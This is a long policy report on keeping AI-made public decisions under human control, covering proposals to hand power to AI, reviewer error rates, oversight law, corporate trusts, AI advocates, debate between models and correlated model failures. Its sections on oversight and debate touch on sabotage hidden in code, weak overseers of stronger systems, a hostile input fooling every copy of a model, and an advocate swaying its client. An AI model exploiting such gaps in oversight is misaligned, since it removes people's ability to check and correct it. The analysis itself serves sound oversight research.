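Adelstein opposes handing power to today's systems. He first wants strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims and that its preferences are stable but open to good arguments. The AI should also be far more intelligent than people, be good at moral philosophy, and have proved itself on less important decisions, such as running a company. Until then, people would make decisions in consultation with AI. He also suggests that humans could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of space.

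He gives several answers to the complaint that this would take away people's right to govern themselves. Voters already hand decisions to representatives, and few people object that children can't vote. He also thinks a human veto would make decisions worse, just as a beginner's veto would not improve the play of former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

The chess comparison assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as winning, as chess players do, but much of politics is a dispute about what to aim for. A beginner who knows nothing about openings may still be the best judge of whether she wants to play chess.

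The proposal also assumes that AI can make real progress in ethics and that people can tell when it has. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives about a 60% chance that anyone could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, though it expects AI to come closer than humans even if it falls short. Critics commenting on the essay for Forethought doubted that anyone could check AI's answers. Philosophers disagree about the right answers, so there is no agreed test. Adelstein suggests asking philosophers whether AI has become better at philosophy than the best humans, but that would test how well it argues, not how well it would govern.

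Another critic warned that whoever can rewrite the AI would control every institution that relies on it. Adelstein replied that an AI controlled by a large company or state would presumably not be wise and virtuous. But a company could build a virtuous system, wait for people to trust it with power, and then change it. He proposes safeguards against such power grabs, including an international project and a rule that rival companies' models must agree before a plan goes ahead. The models' agreement would be less reassuring if they had learned from similar material and shared the same mistakes.

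Finally, the argument depends on judging a government mainly by the quality of its decisions. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines a different view, that those who set an AI's rules may coerce its users, and that only a democratic process could justify this. Its defenders have to show that this coercion occurs. Someone who can switch to another chatbot is hardly coerced, but someone whose taxes and benefits an AI decides has no such choice.

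Adelstein would like an early handover to be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. That would make the proposal much safer, but only if people could still carry out the convention's decision. If AI ran the courts, the police and the power grid, a vote to take back control would depend on the AI's cooperation. The case for handing over power is therefore much stronger once people can verify an AI's motives than it is before then.

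### Setting terms while people still have leverage

According to Duvenaud, people have a lot of influence today but coordinate badly. AI may make it much easier to reach and enforce agreements, but by then people may have less influence over what the agreements contain. *Position* similarly urges governments to pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

People facing more capable AI can still bargain for themselves. Workers at a factory can demand a say over automation while the factory needs them to run it, but the owner has little reason to negotiate once the factory can run without them. Rivers and unborn people never had that opportunity. The Whanganui River owes its legal status to iwi who pressed their own claims against the Crown for generations, and future people can do nothing about a decision until after it has been made.

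Even if people win good terms early, somebody has to enforce them later. Hungary's ombudsman had constitutional protection but lost most of his powers when one party gained enough votes to rewrite the constitution. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own, but they expect such rules to work mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule forces companies to give up, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others.

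Acting too soon is also risky. Rules written today could preserve today's moral mistakes, which is one of Adelstein's main fears, and people will know more about AI in a few years. These are good reasons to leave many detailed rules open to revision, but poor reasons to delay decisions about who commands automated police and soldiers, or which public services must be able to run without AI, because people would find those terms hardest to win after losing their leverage.

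## Human officials with powers over AI-run decisions

While people still have leverage, they could insist that human officials keep certain powers over decisions that AI systems make or shape. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) lists three powers such an official needs: to demand information, to discuss it with whoever is responsible, and to impose a penalty. Kun's example is Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that let any four of 25 elected barons bring a complaint to the king of England, backed by the military force of all 25. The barons could at least tell when the king had wronged them, but an official overseeing an AI system might hold all three powers and never notice a reason to use them.

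### Do human reviewers notice mistakes?

Rules on automated decisions usually rely on a person to catch errors, and the evidence that people do so is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, describes a 2019 experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another experiment, Green and Chen gave some participants an algorithm's risk score for each defendant. According to the review, these participants predicted more accurately than people without the score, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the same experiment showed no gain in accuracy. Both report that the scores affected Black and white defendants unequally.

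Other studies have found that people often override AI recommendations, but their overrides may have little to do with whether the AI made an error. Stevenson and Doleac found in 2024 that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice. A 2025 study found that some judges outperformed an algorithm. They seem to have used facts that it lacked, such as whether a defendant was homeless. Adding those facts to a statistical model improved its predictions of these judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of decisions by judges who had done badly.

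*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. In contrast, the paper also cites a child-welfare hotline where staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when it was wrong. The hotline staff, like the successful judges, probably had their own information about each case. A reviewer who sees only what the AI system shows her has much less information for judging its recommendations.

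Little of this research concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most work on oversight is either theoretical or based on artificial checking exercises. Agents also make errors that are harder to see. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can store an early mistake and reuse it, affecting several later steps. A reviewer who reads only the final report may find it consistent.

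Some inexpensive changes might help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. Managers should limit reviewers' workloads and check for rubber-stamping by sampling cases where reviewers agreed with the AI. Another AI system could also help reviewers, though they would then have to decide how far to trust it.

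### Thirty reviewers and 10,000 decisions

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day about welfare payments, and 0.5% of them, or 50, harm someone. Thirty staff each review 20 decisions chosen at random, which makes 600. The chance that they see at least one harmful decision is:

1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 95%

If the staff recognise only one harmful decision in ten, the chance that they spot one falls to:

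1 − 0.9995^600 ≈ 26%

Hiring more people helps less than one might expect.

| Decisions reviewed each day | Harmful decisions that reviewers recognise | Average number caught, out of 50 | Chance of catching at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | All | 3 | 95% |
| 600 | One in ten | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10,000 | One in ten | 5 | Over 99% |
| 10,000 | All | 50 | 100% |

Reviewing every decision would take 500 staff, and if they recognised one harmful decision in ten, they would miss 45 of the 50. Thirty perfect reviewers, who could check only a sample, would miss 47. Sampling therefore does little to protect each claimant, but it is a good way to find faults in the system, which someone can then correct for everybody.

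How much a low recognition rate matters depends on its cause. If tired staff miss harmful decisions at random, they still have a 95% chance of spotting at least one within ten working days. If they miss nine in ten because those nine involve a kind of harm that nobody can see in a single file, sampling more files will not reveal it. For example, the system might underpay everyone with a certain rare illness by an amount that looks normal in each case.

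Managers can estimate the recognition rate by planting known mistakes among real decisions, as airport security services do with fake images of weapons. This works only for mistakes the managers have thought of. Sampling is also slow to find rare disasters. If one decision in 100,000 were disastrous, the staff would come across one about every 167 working days, and about 17 would happen in that time.

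The calculation assumes a random sample, but the AI system often helps choose which cases people see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues from a small experiment with one model that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. The experiment did not test the reviewers. If a system refers only the cases where it has low confidence, reviewers will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence, so an agency should keep at least part of the sample random.

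The quality of those referrals can also greatly affect how many decisions people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If each reviewer handled 20 cases a day, a service making 10,000 decisions a day would need 196 reviewers for the first system and 148 for the second. An agency that compared only the systems' accuracy before buying one would miss this difference.

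### Europe's duty of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes many systems that screen job applicants or assess claims for benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority.

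The duty was due to apply to such systems from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 covers most of what an overseer should be able to do, but it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. An agency could train its staff, give them a stop button and satisfy an inspector even if the staff recognised only one harmful decision in ten. Regulators could use the time before December 2027 to ask agencies for the results of tests in which staff try to find planted mistakes.

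### Getting the information

Just as a river's guardian needs water samples, an official overseeing an AI system needs to know which version made a decision, what information it had and what it did at each step. She also needs permission to run the system herself. Kun describes a method that researchers originally used to detect discrimination by landlords, in which two people who differ in only one respect, such as ethnicity, apply for the same home. An official could likewise submit two benefit claims that differ only in the claimant's illness and compare the results.

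METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which gave it internal data on how fast the company's research was progressing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Five days after the assessment came out, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it said it was relying on what it expected from future models.

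An outside evaluator with access can contradict a company in public, which is an achievement. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and publishing the evidence might have done more harm than good, but readers have to trust METR on the central finding. A second evaluator with access to the full text could check it without revealing anything to competitors. The arrangement also depends on Anthropic's goodwill, because METR had no legal right to the data.

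An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits, the auditors will have the same reason to be agreeable as the representatives whom bankrupt companies propose for future asbestos victims. The state could avoid this by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

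An annual audit is also slow in an industry where a company may replace its best model several times a year. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators without waiting for a law (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

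Resident evaluators would see problems much earlier than visiting auditors. But they would spend every day with the company's staff and might hope to work there eventually, so they would be more likely to favor the company. The government could move them between companies every few years and bar them from taking jobs at a company they had recently evaluated.

### Replies, delays and lawsuits

The power to require a response to their recommendations has been one of the more durable powers of commissioners for future generations, but AI could make it nearly useless. A ministry could use AI to write a long, polished reply to every recommendation within minutes, and the commissioner's staff would need days to check whether the reasons were sound. The stated reasons might also have little to do with how the AI reached its decision. A useful rule would require a named official to sign each reply,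 keep it short and state what evidence would change the decision, so that the commissioner could look for that evidence.

A delaying veto works only if there is time between a decision and its effect. Israel's commissioner could delay a bill because parliament took weeks to pass it, but an AI system can stop someone's benefits in a second, so somebody has to build in a pause. Many current systems already have stopping points. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Developers presumably chose those limits themselves, so competition could lead them to allow longer runs.

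Delaying individual decisions could also hurt the claimants the official is trying to protect, since they need their money. Delaying changes to the system would usually be better. An agency could run a new version alongside the old one, compare the results and switch only when the official agreed. The MONITOR Act, proposed in Congress, would similarly require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

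An official who sues needs a defendant, evidence and something a court can order. These are hard to find if an agency and its supplier blame each other and nobody has kept the records. The SAFE AI Act would help provide a defendant by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. To gather evidence, the official would need standing to challenge the system as a whole, since the person with the rare illness can't tell from her own payment that there is a pattern. The Los Cedros case suggests asking the court for a simple order. An order to return to the previous version is much easier to check than an order to make the system fair, provided the previous version still works.

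### Anthropic's trust

People who appoint decision-makers can influence every later decision without reviewing each one. Anthropic has given part of this power to a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, for reasons that closely resemble the general case for proxies. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the arrangement in 2023, the company wrote that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a corporation, but that the general public has no contract with it and no way to charge it for harm.

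The Trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors after Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to elect the other three. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their colleagues and successors for renewable one-year terms.

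On paper, the power to choose most of the board makes the Trust stronger than any commissioner for future generations, since none of them could choose most of a government. But for one of the Trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's choice and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on this committee. If the committee and the employees opposed the Trust, it could be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

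The Trust has also left some of its own power unused by not filling a board seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October that one of the Trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. The directors it had chosen therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie.

Trustees' independence is another concern. One trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Trustees who know such jobs are available have a reason to stay on good terms with management, even if they own no shares, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he went easy on the company. The Trust could require a gap before a trustee joins the company, as Israel did between politics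 and its commissioner's post.

It is also unclear what the Trust could do about a single dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who found no explicit rule in the share prospectus that the board decides whether to release such a model. The Trust can replace directors who make a bad decision, but the model may already be in use by then. The 2023 design gives the Trust advance notice of certain major actions, and so some chance to intervene earlier.

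### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has broader formal powers. Stokel-Walker reports that it can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. A memorandum with California's attorney general also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough.

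The committee's power to halt a release is close to an ideal veto for a proxy, because it applies before the harm and to one clearly defined act. But the Foundation owns 26% of the company. If stopping a model cut the company's value by $10 billion, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion, while Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing in a similar case. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees. Christiano can attend commercial board meetings only as an observer.

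A formal power can be of little use in practice, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023 when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, so the episode did not test whether a board would stop a dangerous model. It does show that directors cannot effectively use a power to dismiss if using it would make the company collapse. They would need a successor ready and enough support among the staff.

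### Who could end these arrangements

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseers under the EU's AI Act | The organisation using the AI | The same organisation | EU legislators, who have already postponed the duty |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Not set out in Anthropic's 2023 description | Under the 2023 design, very large majorities of stockholders |
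| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Presumably the Foundation's board | The Foundation, whose wealth includes 26% of OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI, if California's attorney general agrees |
| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding state law |
| Evaluators under the draft SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Presumably the government | Congress; a government could also leave the posts empty |
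| METR's access to Anthropic | Anthropic agreed to let METR in | Donors fund most of METR's work | Anthropic |

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it wanted the Trust to be hard to undo but possible to correct, since few people get such a structure right the first time. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the present structure would take substantial agreement among several parties. The Trust's governing terms were still not public in early October, when loops called on Anthropic to publish them, so outsiders could not tell how large a majority was needed to remove the trustees' powers.

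OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage that an outside party, California's attorney general, has a written agreement to enforce. The attorney general is elected, has a separate budget and does not need the company's approval to stay in office, but may still be reluctant to confront one of the state's most valuable companies. Anthropic's directors must balance profit with the public benefit, but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think the company has wide leeway in deciding what that means.

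Both companies' arrangements also depend on their employees. Anthropic's staff may have the deciding vote on one of the Trust's directors, and OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. A few thousand people who understand the technology therefore have influence over how the companies use it. Like other workers, they could lose that influence if the companies build AI that can do their research.

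## AI systems as advocates for people

Human officials can check only a small part of what an AI system decides. The people affected often know that something has gone wrong but can't say what. An AI advocate, a system that argues or negotiates for a person or group, might help with both problems. It could read a long file in seconds and, unlike a river's guardian, could ask its clients what they want.

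### From instructions to report

Suppose an agency's AI system has underpaid a claimant because she has a rare illness. She tells her advocate what happened, what she wants and what she would settle for. The agency gives the advocate her case file, including the data and rules that the system used. The advocate looks for errors, for instance by resubmitting her claim with a more common illness in place of hers. It then sends its argument to the agency's system or to the official responsible for it. If the agency offers a compromise, the advocate takes the offer to her and accepts only if she agrees. Afterwards it tells her what it argued, what it gave up and how she can appeal.

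One advocate could also act for everyone with the same illness. It could compare their files and find a pattern that isn't visible in any single payment. But some of them may want money now while others want the agency to fix the system, so the advocate would face the same conflict as the lawyers who negotiated for present and future asbestos victims together.

Lawyers owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, and they must not lie to a court. An AI advocate would need similar duties.

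| Duty | What it requires | How it could fail | Who could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty | Pursue the client's aims and nobody else's | The supplier also sells the agency its deciding system | A regulator that licenses suppliers |
| Confidentiality | Keep the client's information from the other side | Both sides store their data with the same company | A data protection authority or a court |
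| Candour towards the client | Tell her about weak points, bad news and mistakes | The advocate tells her what she would like to hear | The regulator, by testing advocates on invented clients |
| Candour towards the decision-maker | Make no false statements | The advocate invents a medical finding | The court or official hearing the case |

Confidentiality is harder to protect with an AI advocate than with a human lawyer. If the agency can run the same model, it can describe a typical claimant and ask what offer the model would advise her to accept. It could then offer the real claimant exactly that, without seeing her instructions.

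Penalties also work differently for AI advocates. A lawyer who is struck off loses her living, but withdrawing one copy of a model achieves very little, so the law would have to penalise the company that supplies the advocate or a named person responsible for its work.

### Should the advocate follow orders?

An advocate for a living client can act as a delegate, who follows the client's instructions, or as a trustee, who uses their own judgement. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice matters. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then had four language models vote on behalf of these imaginary people.

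As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well that person would do after a "yes" and after a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores for each answer:

total = first period + α × second period + α² × third period, and so on

The trustee voted for the answer with the higher total. When α is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Suppose there are only two periods, and "yes" scores 40 now and 70 later, while "no" scores 60 now and 45 later. "Yes" wins 110 to 105 if α is 1, but "no" wins 82.5 to 75 if α is ½. Fulay and colleagues also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

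They compared the votes with each model's default, which is how it voted when it wasn't representing a particular voter. On policies that divide experts, such as immigration and the minimum wage, the defaults were mostly liberal. When trustees gave weight to the long term, their votes moved closer to these defaults.

| Contested policies | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
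| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

Fulay and colleagues also chose five topics on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and climate change. On these topics, trustees usually voted with the experts more often. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican profiles' agreement with experts across the five topics rose from 68% to 87%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, mainly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

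On all five topics, the models' defaults already matched the experts' view, so a trustee that drifted towards its default would have produced the same gain in accuracy. The experiment does not show that a trustee would help a client when the model's default is wrong. The voters were also imaginary, so none could say whether the trustee had served them well. Developers have since released much more capable models.

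Even so, the results are a good reason to make delegation the norm. An advocate can still warn a client, as a good lawyer would, that a settlement will leave her short of money in ten years, and then do what she decides. An advocate that acted on its own view would override poorer and more conservative clients most often.

That solution fails when the client can no longer decide. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, studied this problem in advance care planning, in which people say what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to choose. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, practised training an AI agent to be their proxy. They told it which activities and goals mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of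 life. For each, they decided whether they would want resuscitation before seeing the agent's recommendation.

The participants accepted 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 87%. In nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person changed their mind. The agent therefore matched people's first choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies misjudged patients' wishes about a third of the time. The agent had an easier task than those proxies, because the participants had just described their preferences and could correct it after every round.

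In the nine changes of mind, the agent's reasons may have helped people to think, as Sim and colleagues suggest, or the agent may have talked them out of what they wanted with a confident explanation. Either way, an advocate can change the instructions it is supposed to carry out. Asking the client for her own answer first, as this study did, at least leaves a record of when that happens.

An AI proxy would matter most to people who have nobody else, and six of the fifteen participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Some participants imagined the AI defending their wishes if relatives disagreed, while others wanted a human to approve whatever it decided. Human approval is safer, but it requires someone willing to take the responsibility, and those six had no such person.

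### Arguing before a less capable judge

A loyal advocate can still lose if the judge cannot follow the argument. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and his co-authors proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. The method depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie. If so, the honest side should usually win, even when the judge could not have found the answer alone.

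*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early results on AI debate, which were mixed. In 2024, Khan and co-authors found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. But those debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In another 2024 study, where debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

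Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. The researchers also used AI models as judges.

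| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People who questioned one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, by weighted vote after a debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72% | 48% |

Debate clearly improved people's answers, but 58% accuracy is too low for decisions about someone's income, since guessing would have got half the answers right. The final gap between debate and the single adviser, 58% against 49%, is weaker evidence than the improvement within the debate group, because with fewer than 100 judges in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, although they made up only 28% of the sample. An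 agency could act on confident verdicts and send the rest to someone with more time.

Officials may often hear the deciding system's explanation and nothing from the claimant, much like a judge with a single adviser. If one-sided advice does not help judges find the truth, the official needs an advocate for the claimant as much as the claimant does.

Other evidence suggests that oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes tests from 2025 in which researchers had weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for sabotage hidden in code. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. At any gap in ratings, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but in every game they succeeded less often as the systems they oversaw became stronger.

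The benefit of debate depends on more than the size of the gap, however. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, the gap was widest for people and for small models such as Gemma. People improved after a debate, but none of the small models improved significantly, and Gemma got much worse. Replacing human judges with small, cheap models could therefore remove the benefit.

Changing the format may help a weak judge more than making the debaters more persuasive. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the two AI systems work together to reduce their dispute to a simple point that the judge can check. This method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. In the benefits case, the advocate and the deciding system might agree that the outcome depends on whether a doctor's letter arrived before a deadline, which an official could look up.

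A model may argue less persuasively for some clients than for others. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour. The clients most at risk are probably those whose views the model would override if it were their trustee, because its default is against them in both roles.

### Ten advocates with the same fault

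A claimant who doubts one advocate could consult several. Suppose each of ten advocates has a 30% chance of missing a particular harm. If they make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten miss it is:

0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006, or about 6 in a million

If ten AI advocates are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they can all miss a problem together 30% of the time, so having ten gives no more protection than having one.

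Real advocates would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. A simple way to model this is to suppose that the ten behave like copies in a fraction r of cases and independently in the rest:

chance that all ten miss the harm = r × 0.3 + (1 − r) × 0.3^10

In this model, r is also the correlation between any two advocates' mistakes.

| Correlation between mistakes | Chance that all ten miss the harm |
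| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 in a million |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.68 | 20% |
| 1 | 30% |

With a correlation of only 0.1, total failure is about 5,000 times more likely than with complete independence. Other patterns of overlap between mistakes would change the figures in the middle rows, but even a small overlap can undo most of the benefit of using multiple systems.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), AI agents bet on the answers to 50 questions, and the average correlation between agents running the same model was 0.68. At that level, ten agents are equivalent to only 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent working alone.

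Buying from several companies helps less than one might hope, because their models can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training data is one possible cause. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, and concludes that counting providers can overstate diversity.

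*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such figures. Models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, not because the models share a flaw. The cause affects the choice of remedy, since a differently trained model may correct a shared flaw, while a hard case may need better evidence or a specialist. The cause matters less to the claimant, because her advocates all miss the harm either way.

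Copies also share weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one hostile input can make every agent built on the same model fail, and that their agreement then looks like reliability. If an agency found wording that made one advocate overlook a cut in payments, it could use that wording against every claimant.

The best precaution is to plant errors and measure how often all the advocates miss the same one, rather than to count how many brands of AI are represented. Advocates should also reach their conclusions separately before they discuss them. When Carro and colleagues had copies of one model deliberate in panels of three, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 26% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the correct answer only 18% of the time. In panels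 of three different models, the corresponding rates were 19% and 26%, though this reversal could be due to chance. The evidence for the reversal was much stronger in panels of seven.

### Who can afford a good advocate, and who supplies it

Cheap AI advocates could help poor people most, because many of them now challenge official decisions without help. But in a negotiation, an advocate's skill matters mainly relative to the other side's. Nash's rule divides the gains equally only because he assumed equal skill. Suppose a landlord and a tenant would gain a combined 100 by renewing a lease. With equally good advocates, each might get 50. If the landlord pays for a system that rehearses the negotiation thousands of times and wins him 70, the tenant gets 30, even if her free advocate is much better than the one she had last year.

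Governments could pay for representation, as some do in criminal cases. A court could also limit how much computing power each side may use, or give both sides the same model. A shared model would equalise skill, but it would make shared faults more likely and let each side predict the other's advice. It would not guarantee equal service either, since the same models treated rich and poor voters differently in the delegate and trustee experiment. Equal results on test cases might be a better standard, with extra public money for advocates that do badly for particular groups.

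The company that supplies an AI advocate is a risk to rich and poor clients alike. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread trustee-like AI could concentrate decision-making power in the companies that provide the models. With one update, a supplier could make millions of advocates slightly more likely to recommend settling, and each client would see only advice that sounded sensible. The supplier might have a commercial reason to do this, because a government agency is a much bigger customer than any claimant. This is the same problem as a bankrupt company proposing the representative for its future victims, except that one supplier could serve most people in a country.

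Some rules against capture would be fairly simple. No company should supply the advocates for both sides of a dispute, or the advocate for someone in a dispute with the company itself. The client should be able to change advocates and take her file with her. Regulators could pose as clients with strong cases and check whether the advocate gives in too early. They would need to repeat these tests after every update, because an update could make a loyal advocate disloyal.

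### Writing people's interests into the deciding system's rules

Another option is for the AI system making the decisions to look after people itself. Developers already publish documents, often called constitutions, that set out how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Anthropic released one for Claude in 2023 that draws partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI has had its Model Spec since 2024 and, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, revises it in response to public feedback and experience with its models.

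In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. The draft concentrates on human control and is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

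Written rules have a large advantage over advocates because they can protect people who never complain. If training works, a good rule applies to all 10,000 decisions made in a day before any of them harms anyone. But a company can write an excellent rule and still fail to train a model that follows it. General rules also leave many cases undecided. For example, a rule that humans must stay in control does not settle how much a claimant with a rare illness should get.

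*Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares a model in this position to a judge deciding a case in which statutes and precedents support several answers. She has to balance competing interests, which raises the question of whose values she should use. Human judges usually publish their reasons, and a higher court can overrule them. Someone who thinks a model has misread its constitution can complain to the company that wrote the constitution.

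Morris and Peng, fellows of a programme run by Electric Sheep, make a similar criticism. They compare Anthropic's constitution with Ecuador's, which lets anyone bring a claim on nature's behalf, and object that Anthropic writes and enforces its own document while outsiders have no way to challenge it. The criticism is broadly fair, although customers can leave and governments can pass laws.

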